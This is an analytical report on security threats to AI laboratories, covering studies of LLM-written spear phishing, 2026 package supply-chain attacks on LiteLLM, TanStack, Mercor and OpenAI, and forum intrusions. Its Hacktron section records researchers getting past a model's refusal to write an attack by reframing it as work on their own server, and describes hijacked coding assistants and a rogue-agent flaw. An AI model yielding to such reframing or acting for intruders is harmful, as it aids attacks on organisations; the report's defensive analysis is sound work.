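Security training often teaches people to look for clumsy wording and impersonal greetings. Language models can remove both cheaply. The best-known early test of phishing emails written by these models is Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Its 101 participants, mostly from universities, had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and didn't know the study was about phishing. The researchers divided them at random into four groups and recorded who clicked a link.

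The AI models looked up each person online and wrote them an email based on what they found. These emails did as well as those written by human experts, and human corrections improved the results very little. But each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 72 per cent. The human experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the models wrote a separate one for each person. The study showed convincingly that targeted emails work better than ordinary spam, but it couldn't establish that models write as well as people given the same task.

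It is now a historical result because the models it used, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same participants and click rates, so it is not a new measurement.

In August 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues published a much larger field experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which tested 7,741 employees of a German university. Language models received only an email address, searched the web for information about its owner and wrote a message. For a separate group of 100 people, an experienced security researcher did the same by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing.

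| Study | Type of email | People who received it | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary spam | About 25 | 12% |
| | Human experts, one email for the group | About 25 | 54% |
| | AI, personalised | About 25 | 54% |
| | AI, personalised, with human corrections | About 25 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Human, generic | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| | AI, generic | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| | AI, personalised | 3,177 | 10.4% |
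| | Human, personalised | 99 | 24.2% |

(The German paper gives 10.0 per cent for personalised AI emails because it includes those that never arrived.)

Given the same information, the human writer did more than twice as well as the models. This doesn't show that people still have the advantage, because Czybik and colleagues deliberately used small models that ran on a single graphics chip, as a criminal who wanted to avoid attention might. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. An attacker with a current commercial model and unsuspecting targets would probably get more clicks.

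The paper's claim that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate is less well supported. The researchers had found nothing online about most recipients of the generic emails, and such people may behave differently. In small comparison groups of people who did have information online, generic emails had click rates of between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent. Personalisation itself may therefore come closer to doubling the click rate.

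More information about a person didn't make the emails better. People with the most material online clicked on personalised emails only half as often as the rest, apparently because the models missed the telling details in so much text. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28 per cent with each added level of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, which is another reason why detail can backfire. The participants knew the emails were fake and were only stating what they would do, so the study can't predict clicks in a real inbox. Field data are scarce partly for ethical reasons. For the same reasons, *Context-Aware Spear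 Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious such emails seem instead of sending them to the people they describe.

An intruder who controls one employee's account can use it to send phishing emails to colleagues from inside the organisation. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested such internal emails at a university and found that those written by language models worked about as well as those written by people.

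The biggest change in spear phishing is its cost. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write to them by hand, whereas their AI system did it for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues paid about three cents. Spear phishing once took too much effort to use on more than a few valuable targets, but attackers can now use it on the rest of a laboratory's staff.

Email filters may not reliably stop phishing. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their phishing emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. Heiding and colleagues had better results using a language model as the filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to tell how often such a filter would block legitimate mail at a company that receives thousands of messages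 a day.

Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring multi-factor authentication for all critical services. This is sound but incomplete, because a relay can still capture a code from someone who clicks a well-written link. A security key works the same way whoever wrote the email.

### Why one mistake among 200 employees is likely

Suppose attackers write to 200 employees, and each has a 2 per cent chance of entering a password, independently of the others. Each person then has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding the mistake. The chance that all 200 avoid it is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times:

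0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

The chance that at least one person makes a mistake is therefore about 98 per cent. The assumed rate of 2 per cent is fairly optimistic. At Cloudflare, whose staff are well trained, up to 4 per cent of the people who received the texts entered their passwords (three of at least 76).

Better vigilance changes the result little. If training reduced each person's risk by 9.5 per cent, as it reduced clicks in San Diego, the chance of at least one mistake would fall from 98.2 to 97.4 per cent. Halving each person's risk would still leave the chance at 87 per cent. It would fall below 5 per cent only if each employee made no more than one mistake in about 3,900 such messages, which is unreasonable to expect of anyone. A laboratory should therefore assume that somebody will enter a password on a fake page, and choose controls that make that password useless to the attacker.

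Employees are not fooled independently, because they all read much the same message. A poor one may fool nobody, while a good one may fool many people at once. If half of all phishing messages never work and the other half fool each reader with a probability of 4 per cent, the average risk is still 2 per cent, but the chance that a given message catches at least one of 200 people drops to about 50 per cent. When the message is one of the better half, the laboratory should expect about eight stolen passwords, twice the four that the simple calculation predicts. Attackers who send four different messages raise their chance of at least one success back to about 94 per cent.

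If the first employee to receive a strange message warns the rest, later readers are less likely to fall for it. The calculation leaves out this effect, which is the best argument for training.

### The case for training people to report

All 200 employees must be careful to prevent every mistake, but any one of them can raise the alarm. If each employee had just a 2 per cent chance of reporting a message promptly, the same calculation would give a 98 per cent chance of at least one report. The assumption that employees act independently is no safer here, since a message that fools many people will also produce fewer reports.

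Field evidence on employee reporting is encouraging. Lain and colleagues' 15-month study, in which training failed to prevent clicks, also found that the company could quickly detect new phishing campaigns from employees' reports. Employees kept reporting over long periods, and the company could handle the number of reports. Ho and colleagues' trial measured clicks and time spent on the lessons but not reports, so its discouraging result is not evidence about whether training can improve reporting.

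Cloudflare trains all employees to report anything suspicious, even though more than 90 per cent of the reports turn out to be harmless. The first reports arrived about a minute after the first phishing texts, and eight minutes later the security team had warned the whole company. Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees who had entered their passwords. It considers this important because people who fear punishment tend to hide their mistakes, and the security team then loses time it could have used to end a stolen session.

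Reports still come too late for the first victim of a relay, because the attacker takes the session within seconds. Twilio's employees also reported the texts, and the company had been warning about the attackers' tactics for several weeks when it discovered the intrusion.

Employees may also be less likely to report personalised messages. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, as emails became more personal, participants who didn't intend to click became less likely to report them and more likely to simply delete them. If people do the same at work, a laboratory's security team will hear least about the messages that attackers have tailored most carefully. Laboratories could train employees to report suspicious messages instead of just deleting them.

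## Infected software packages: Mercor and OpenAI in 2026

Attackers can get onto an employee's computer without sending the employee anything. In 2026 they added malicious code to free software that programmers download every day. One attack in March led to a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to several AI laboratories. Another in May infected two employees' devices at OpenAI, and the attackers took credentials from the company's code repositories. These are *supply-chain attacks*, which reach victims through software or suppliers the victims trust.

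### How a package gives an attacker a developer's access

A *package* is ready-made code for a common task, such as sending requests to a website. Programmers download packages from public *registries*, mainly npm for the JavaScript language and PyPI for Python. Most packages need other packages, which the installer fetches automatically. An engineer who installs one package may therefore get dozens, written by people they have never heard of.

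Some packages run code during installation, and others run when a program loads them. Either way, the code has the same access as the engineer, so it can read the access keys for cloud services, databases and code repositories that developers' machines tend to hold. Security keys can't stop malicious code from copying these secrets or session tokens.

The attacker may still need to deceive someone, but that person can be the package's maintainer, who works somewhere else. In September 2025 an attacker phished one npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages. Together these packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The phishing email went to the maintainer, so the companies that used the packages could not filter or report it.

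Automatic updates then spread the malicious version. Most projects accept any compatible new release of the packages they use, according to research by Decan and Mens cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). A project can instead *pin* a package by naming the exact version to install.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It used LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI services from different companies. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud keys and similar secrets, and sent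 them to a server outside LiteLLM's control.

LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its release process. Attackers had reportedly compromised Trivy and stolen credentials that let them publish LiteLLM packages. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned its package versions.

Mercor confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). This seems accurate, since TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* linked more than 2,500 organisations to the attack in August. Researchers attribute the malicious code to a group called TeamPCP.

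A different group, the extortion gang Lapsus$, said it had Mercor's data. Nolan reported that the gang claimed up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, while Smalley reported hundreds of gigabytes in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the gang had some real data, but they can't show how much. When Biometric Update published *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, Mercor had not confirmed whether the leak was authentic or how large it was.

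Mercor published its findings on 25 June, after investigating the attack with outside specialists, including Google's security firm Mandiant. Mercor (2026) reported that the attack affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, but no employee data. It said the effect on customer information was also very limited, because many customers run their projects on their own platforms.

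Mercor gave no numbers, but even a small share of its five million experts could be a lot of people. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) described a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people, which would be less than 1 per cent of those experts. Mercor also hasn't explained publicly how the intruders used the stolen credentials to reach the data.

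### What a data contractor knows about its customers

A laboratory that wants its next model to give better medical advice might ask a contractor to hire doctors to write difficult questions, compare the model's answers and grade them with a scoring guide. The contractor then holds the questions, the grades and the guide. Together they reveal which skills the laboratory is working on, what it counts as a good answer, and roughly how much human feedback it buys. A rival could reuse much of this without seeing the laboratory's code.

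A contractor with several such customers holds this kind of material from all of them, so one breach can expose several laboratories. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, Mercor doesn't tell its experts whose AI they are training. This limits what any one expert can leak, but it doesn't help if someone copies Mercor's own records.

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to Wired reporting summarised in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, and other laboratories reconsidered theirs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating.

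It remains unclear whether any training methods leaked. Nolan described reports about exposed client datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. Mercor knows the most about what the intruders took, but it has an interest in playing down the loss. It shared specific findings privately with each customer. In June it wrote that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. If true, this suggests the customers found the damage tolerable, though they may also have needed the data too much to leave. Mercor didn't name the laboratories, so its statement doesn't show whether Meta has returned.

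### TanStack and the two devices at OpenAI

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript packages for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions across 42 TanStack packages, according to GitHub's *GHSA-G7CV-RXG3-HMPX* (2026). They did this in six minutes by misusing TanStack's own automated release system, without stealing an npm password. StepSecurity, the security firm that detected the attack, pointed out that the malicious packages therefore carried valid provenance records, which show where a package came from but not whether it is safe.

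The malicious code ran during installation and collected credentials from the machine. It then published infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on this campaign, the attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the two PyPI packages was the official Python package of Mistral, a French AI laboratory, so laboratories can also pass an infection on to their customers.

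At OpenAI, the malware infected two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes unauthorised access to "a limited subset" of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open. The attackers took some credentials from the repositories, but OpenAI found no sign that they had taken other information or code. It also found no effect on customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

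OpenAI isolated the infected devices and the affected accounts, and ended the users' open sessions. It *rotated* every credential in the affected repositories, issuing new ones and disabling the old ones. It also temporarily restricted the systems that deploy new code. Otherwise, someone with a stolen credential might have altered OpenAI's products during the investigation.

### Replacing the signing certificates

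The attack also exposed *signing certificates* stored in the affected repositories, including those for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. A company uses these certificates to mark an app as its own, and a Mac checks the mark before it opens the app. A thief with OpenAI's certificate could make malware look like a genuine copy of ChatGPT. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse but replaced the certificates as a precaution.

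Replacing a certificate takes time because cancelling the old one also affects genuine apps signed with it. Once OpenAI cancelled its old Mac certificate, macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with it, including the real ChatGPT. OpenAI set the cancellation for 12 June, which gave Mac users 30 days to update.

In the meantime, OpenAI relied on a second check called *notarisation*, in which Apple approves software that a developer submits. OpenAI arranged for Apple to stop approving new software under the old certificate, so a Mac would refuse a newly made fake by default, though a determined user could still override the warning. OpenAI also checked past approvals for software it hadn't made, and promised to cancel the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

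It had gone through the same procedure a month earlier. On 31 March an automated job that signed its Mac apps had downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. In OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the company concluded that the malware had probably failed to copy the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job ran its steps. It replaced the certificate anyway and scheduled the old one's cancellation for 8 May. The TanStack attack exposed the replacement three days after that date. (Google linked the March campaign to a North Korean group, according to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026). The news site has no connection to the library.)

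A laboratory can avoid much of this trouble by keeping signing certificates out of its code repositories. A separate machine can store the certificate and sign approved apps without releasing the certificate. An intruder on an engineer's laptop might still request a signature, but the machine would record the request and could require a second person to approve it.

### A minimum age for new packages

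OpenAI blamed the March incident on two settings in the signing job. The job used a movable label, which can point to different code over time, instead of a fixed version. It also had no minimum age for new packages.

A minimum-age rule makes the installer ignore any version published too recently. In pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, the default minimum is one day, according to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. If an engineer asks for a package whose newest version is three hours old, pnpm won't use that version. Pinning also keeps out new malware, but only until the engineer chooses a newer version, while the age rule still applies when they do.

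After the March incident, OpenAI began introducing the rule in phases. The two infected devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. This attack came 41 days after the first. A large company may well need several weeks to change the settings on every developer's machine, and OpenAI gives no other reason for the delay. OpenAI could have started with employees who had access to signing certificates, but it doesn't say what order it followed.

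The rule works because people usually detect malicious packages quickly:

| Malicious release | Published | Time until detection or removal |
|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and others | September 2025 | Removed after about two hours |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | Blocked after about 40 minutes |
| TanStack | 11 May 2026 | Detected within about 20 minutes |
| LiteLLM, second attack | 21 October 2026 | Removed after about two hours |

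A one-day wait would have been long enough in all four cases. It would also have stopped the malicious Axios versions, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns*. Some attacks last longer. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. He calculated that a two-week wait would have stopped nine. The second week would have stopped one more attack but delayed every update by another week.

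*On dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that these figures come from a time when few people waited. If everyone waits, there will be fewer early victims to notice an attack, and detection may take longer. This is a fair criticism of the exact numbers, but detection doesn't depend only on victims. StepSecurity credits its package-analysis tool with finding the TanStack attack, and such a tool can examine a package that nobody has installed.

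According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), TanStack acknowledged that the attack on its packages might have gone unnoticed far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

Critics quoted by Socket, a security company, argue that a capable attacker can wait until the minimum age has passed. An attacker could write code that stays inactive for a week. But the code would be public during that week, so scanners and researchers could study it and might detect the attack. The rule also makes attacks much harder for anyone who uses code that acts immediately.

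### Urgent fixes and exceptions

The rule's main drawback is that it also delays new versions that fix security flaws, leaving a company exposed to attacks on flaws that are already public. *YUL* (2026), a paper about packages and AI coding tools, warns that minimum ages add days to a delay that is already long at many projects. An extra day matters little for most updates but can matter a great deal when attackers are already using the flaw that an update fixes.

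Companies make exceptions to the waiting period for urgent fixes. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a project whose one-day waiting rule blocked such a fix, so the developers added the package to a list of exempt packages. pnpm installs the newest version of any package on that list, whatever its age, so the package stays unprotected until someone removes it. A safer exception covers one version and ends once the fix is in place.

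The laboratory also has to check that the fix is real. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* points out that the rule can't distinguish a maintainer's urgent repair from an attacker's release. Sonatype sells competing protections, but it is right about this. An attacker who controls a package can describe malware as an emergency fix, so the laboratory should look for confirmation outside the package, such as a security notice from an independent researcher.

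An attacker compromised LiteLLM a second time by exploiting a rule that the company had loosened to work faster. LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. In October 2026, it temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release so that it could publish fixes more often. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that the attacker had stolen tokens for several staff accounts. The attacker used one to start a malicious release and another to approve it, so requiring two engineers gave no protection.

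The intruder got in with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. LiteLLM noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file containing it, but never cancelled the key. Wang adds that restoring the stricter rule would not have been enough, because the intruder also held an owner's token and could have switched the rule off. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, though no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

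Socket suggests a short wait before installing new package versions on developers' machines and a longer one for systems that serve customers. This suits a company mainly worried about a broken product, but it is probably a mistake for a laboratory worried about stolen credentials, since OpenAI's losses in May began on employees' devices.

### What each intruder could reach

The same TanStack malware did much more damage at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. On 11 May, it ran on the company's build machines and copied credentials. The company replaced the stolen credentials but missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). On 14 May, an intruder used the missed credential, which belonged to an automated account, and began copying all of the company's code repositories. Grafana Labs then received a ransom demand and refused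 to pay.

The intruder also changed code, and Grafana Labs found and reversed the changes on 17 May. Mandiant later found no evidence of tampering in public code or in the code that Grafana Labs delivers to users. That finding doesn't rule out changes to internal code, which at an AI laboratory would include the code that filters data.

| Case | First machine | What the intruder could reach | What limited the loss |
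|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | An automated job that signed Mac apps | The Mac signing certificate | Probably the order of the job's steps |
| Mercor, March | Not made public | Data about experts and customers; the amount is disputed | Many customers used their own platforms |
| OpenAI, May | Two employees' devices | Some of the code repositories open to those employees, with signing certificates | The employees' limited access, and rotated credentials |
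| Grafana Labs, May | Build machines | All code repositories, through one missed credential | The intruder did not get into customers' systems |

In each case, the damage depended more on which credentials the malware could find than on the malware itself. Grafana Labs has since moved to credentials that expire quickly and work only for narrow tasks. If an automated account can open only the repository it works on, a missed credential for that account exposes only that repository.

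OpenAI's account calls for some caution for the same reason. The company published it on 13 May, two days after the attack, which is early to be sure of its findings. Grafana Labs believed on the same date that it had replaced every stolen credential, and learned three days later that it had not. OpenAI did have help from an outside forensics firm, and the published accounts mention no later misuse.

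A laboratory has less control over a contractor's security than over its own. OpenAI can set a minimum package age on its own machines, but that setting has no effect at Mercor. After the breach, Mercor began to audit its outside packages, rotate its credentials regularly and monitor its systems around the clock. A laboratory can require such measures in the contract, before a breach happens.

A laboratory can also keep the work on its own platform, so that there is less to steal from the contractor's servers. Mercor credits this arrangement with limiting the harm to its customers. However, the contractor's experts then need accounts at the laboratory, and anyone who hijacks one gains an insider's access. These accounts need security keys as much as employees' accounts do, and each should give access only to the project that the expert is working on.

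## Two intrusions through OpenAI's discussion forums

Two known intrusions at OpenAI began in discussion forums. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum that was valuable because employees discussed their work there. In July 2026 three security researchers broke into OpenAI's public community forum, and from there reached employees' accounts and a private code repository. The public forum had little worth stealing except login tokens, which also worked on ChatGPT.

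### The staff forum, 2023

The public learned of the first intrusion more than a year later, when the New York Times reported it on 4 July 2024. The newspaper relied on two anonymous sources, according to Hollingworth's *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (2024). The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technologies from employees' discussions. But the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI develops and stores its AI, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Hack Exposes Employee Forum, Raises Broader Security Concerns* (2024).

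ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that the intrusion was not thought to have exposed training data, algorithms, results or customer data. It is hard to see how someone could steal design details without learning anything about algorithms. Most likely, the hacker saw conversations about the technology but no code. Such conversations can still be very useful to a rival. How much the hacker learned depends on how detailed the discussions were, which OpenAI has not made public.

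OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had stolen no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without government ties. Hollingworth reports that they didn't inform outside authorities either.

The absence of customer data is a fair reason not to alarm customers, but it is irrelevant to the loss of technical knowledge. The hacker's apparent independence is a weaker reason, because an individual can sell what they find, and OpenAI published no evidence for its view of who the hacker was. Some employees instead saw that independence as a cause for concern, arguing that if a private individual could get in, a foreign adversary such as China could too, according to GZERO Media's *oh btw openai got hacked and didnt tell us*. OpenAI could have told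 the authorities in confidence without revealing a weakness to other hackers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former technical programme manager at OpenAI, made a similar argument about national security. In a podcast interview, he said that OpenAI had fired him after he raised security concerns with the board. OpenAI denied this to the New York Times and said it disagreed with his "characterizations of our security", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. The public evidence doesn't establish why he lost his job, but his point about foreign states doesn't depend on that, and OpenAI's brief reply doesn't refute it.

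### From the public forum to a private repository, July 2026

On 23 July 2026, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron AI found a flaw in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's community forum. Two days later they controlled the server that hosted the forum. The flaw was in a third-party component for processing images. Its developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse hadn't adopted the fix, according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026).

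The researchers found tokens on the server that belonged to people who had logged in to the forum. To their surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint. The researchers took over several employees' accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). One of these employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to the company's private area on GitHub. The researchers used that connection to reach a repository named Monorepo.

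Nobody had to deceive an employee. A security key would probably have made no difference, because the researchers took tokens issued after the login.

To prove they had got in, the researchers told the employee's Codex to suggest a change to a documentation file. The change would have added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (proof of concept) and links to two of the researchers' social media accounts. The researchers say OpenAI didn't accept it.

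Deutscher writes that they sent OpenAI a first report about three hours after breaking into the forum, then took over the employee's account to see how far the problem went. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report, and Discourse fixed its own flaw the day it heard of it. A notice on OpenAI's forum dated 27 July announced that the forum was back, so it had apparently gone offline in the meantime.

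OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report security flaws. The payment covered only the flaw in OpenAI's login system, because the forum was formally outside the programme, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack* is therefore only partly right to call the work an authorised security test.

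### What the two accounts leave open

Hacktron says its researchers did not read or download OpenAI's source code. OpenAI says its review of GitHub found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata (details about files, such as their names and dates) and code changes.

Both statements can be true. Anyone who suggests a change has to look up a few details of the repository first, and the "code changes" may be the researchers' own suggestion. But if they were changes by OpenAI's engineers, the researchers saw at least a little source code, because the record of a change shows the lines it alters. OpenAI's statement doesn't include the number of reads or their contents.

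Neither account shows that Hacktron was the first to use this route. The fix for the image component had been available for about a year, so others could have studied the flaw and looked for sites that still had it. OpenAI cancelled the affected tokens and sessions, which would shut out any earlier intruder who relied on them. In its statement, OpenAI didn't say whether there had been an earlier intruder or how long forum tokens had worked on ChatGPT.

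It is also uncertain how much a thief could have taken. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that Monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets, though probably not its model weights. Hacktron can't confirm this because its researchers chose not to look. They called the reach of the hijacked accounts "huge", but only "theoretically". Employees can connect GitHub, Slack and email, among other services, to their accounts. A thief who copied a whole repository might have set off alarms that a single suggestion did not. The rejected suggestion is also a weak test of OpenAI's code review, because it was signed with a security firm's name, and an attacker would be unlikely to sign a harmful change that way.

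Hacktron sells security tools, so it has an interest in making the intrusion sound dramatic, and OpenAI has an interest in playing it down. OpenAI did take the wider problem seriously. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that after this intrusion and the Hugging Face attack the company moved 25 per cent of its production engineers to defence, and that they found and fixed "a number of serious issues". The intrusion became public in September, when Hacktron published its account.

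### How AI models sped up the work

The researchers had a special version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals, but it failed to produce attack code that worked reliably on the forum. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which succeeded within hours. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that the new model had at first refused to write an attack on a remote server, so the researchers had it work on their own forum. Refusals are a weak protection because a model can't easily tell whether such work is honest testing.

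People directed the operation throughout, but according to NDTV's *OpenAI Hack In Under 72 Hours*, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the later work. The operation took less than 72 hours and cost under $3,000 in AI fees.

The change of model is the best evidence that AI mattered, because the people and the flaw stayed the same. However, the researchers may also have learned from their failed attempts. By Hacktron's own estimate, such work once took a well-resourced team months. The three researchers were professionals, so the case is evidence that AI speeds up experts, but it doesn't show what a beginner could achieve. Criminals can apparently get similar tools. The security firm ThreatDown told the Wall Street Journal that illicit access to the kind of account Hacktron used costs as little as $800.

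The main consequence for defenders is that old flaws become more dangerous. A company could once hope that nobody would spend months turning an obscure bug into a working attack. If the work takes days, that hope is less reasonable, and so is waiting a year to install a fix.

### A token should open only one service

The flaw in Discourse gave the researchers control of a forum. They could go further because OpenAI's tokens allowed too much. A forum needs to know who is writing and very little else, so a token issued for it should be useless anywhere else. In a well-designed system, the login works like this:

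1. An employee clicks "Sign in with OpenAI" on the forum, and the browser goes to OpenAI's login service.
2. After checking the employee's identity, the login service issues a signed token. The token names the service it is meant for, known as its *audience*, and lists what its holder may do, known as its *scope*. For a forum, the scope might be to read the employee's name and email address.
3. The forum checks the token and lets the employee in.
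4. If a thief presents the same token to ChatGPT, ChatGPT sees that the audience is the forum and refuses it.

Hacktron attributed the problem to a misconfiguration in OpenAI's single sign-on system. OpenAI responded by narrowing the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens, which suggests that they had been too broad. OpenAI has not described the mistake in detail.

A narrow scope limits the damage if a service fails to check a token's audience, and the audience check limits the damage if the login service grants too much access. A laboratory can test both by taking a token from each minor service and trying it on each important one. Any token that works exposes a flaw, and this test would probably have revealed OpenAI's before Hacktron did.

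Short token lifetimes work well against a single theft of stored tokens, but much less well against an intruder who stays on the server. Suppose 300 employees each log in to a forum once every 30 days, at evenly spread times, so that about ten log in each day. If tokens last 30 days, a thief who copies the server's contents once gets 300 working tokens. If they last one hour, the thief gets fewer than one on average. But a thief who stays on the server for three days can collect about 30 of these one-hour tokens as people log in, and use each one before it expires.

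Employees can avoid this weakness by answering questions on the public forum from an account created only for that purpose, with no link to Codex, GitHub or Slack. Someone who breaks into the forum could then post under an employee's name but could not reach the company's code. People tend to use whichever account is already open, so a written rule is unlikely to be enough. The login service should also block work accounts from signing in to public sites.

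### AI assistants connected to company systems

The forum tokens led to source code because an employee had connected an AI assistant to the code. Such connections are useful, and companies keep adding them. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) began letting ChatGPT users search their files in Box, Dropbox and SharePoint, as they already could in Google Drive. For a separate feature that draws on a company's data sources, OpenAI notes that the connected account's permissions still apply and that administrators can review access by role or group.

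Those permissions stop an employee from using the assistant to see forbidden files, but an intruder who takes over the employee's account gets the same permissions. The assistant also lets the intruder search several services quickly through one login. Erik Avakian, an adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, told Plumb that coding agents can navigate code much faster than a human attacker.

Intruders might also create an assistant of their own. The security firm Zenity Labs found a flaw in ChatGPT that could let a single phishing link set up an AI agent inside a victim's organisation, with a real employee's access. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June 2026. If such an agent keeps running after the employee changes their password, the intruder keeps that access. A company cleaning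 up a hijacked account should therefore also check which agents and connections the account has created.

The best protection is to give an assistant fewer rights than the employee who uses it, and to decide on each right separately:

| Right | What an intruder could do with it | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | Copy methods and look for secrets | Connect only the repositories the task needs |
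| Suggest changes | Submit altered code under the employee's name | Require a person to review each change |
| Merge changes into the main code | Alter the company's software unaided | Withhold this right from assistants |
| Read chat and email | Collect plans, and learn whom to deceive next | Leave these unconnected unless a task needs them |

Read access is the hardest permission to limit in a repository like Monorepo. A *monorepo* is a single repository that holds the code of many projects. On GitHub, a company can require reviews before anyone merges a change, but Plumb points out that this doesn't limit what an account can see. GitHub sets read access for a whole repository, so an assistant that needs one folder can read all of them. Avakian advises moving code into a separate repository when it needs a different level of protection. Splitting up the code makes an assistant less useful,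 because it can no longer see how all the parts fit together. For a laboratory, a sensible compromise is to keep ordinary product code together and put unpublished training methods in repositories that only the teams working on them can open.

Avakian also recommends giving each coding agent its own identity, with credentials that expire quickly. The logs then show which actions the agent took, and the company can switch it off without locking out the employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raised the risk that an agent could show employees restricted files. To avoid this, the agent should open a file only if its own permissions and those of the person asking both allow it.

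These limits work only if the laboratory knows which connections exist. Avakian suggests starting with each agent's credential and working out what it can read, change and reach through other systems. Employees often connect assistants themselves, so a laboratory may have to search for these credentials before it can restrict them. It can also require employees to touch their security key whenever they connect a new service or open a sensitive one through an assistant, which an attacker with only a stolen forum token could not do.

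## Access held for months: Microsoft and exposed research clusters

The published accounts of breaches at OpenAI and its suppliers don't describe a hidden intruder who kept access to a frontier laboratory's training cluster for months. Such an intruder could still exist, because quiet intrusions rarely become public.

The closest well-documented cases happened outside AI laboratories. Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft's corporate email in November 2023, and in March 2024 they were still using what they had stolen. Over roughly the same months, criminals took over computing clusters that companies and educational institutions used for AI work and had left open to the internet.

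### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

Microsoft calls the hackers Midnight Blizzard, and they are also known as Cozy Bear. The American and British governments attribute the group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

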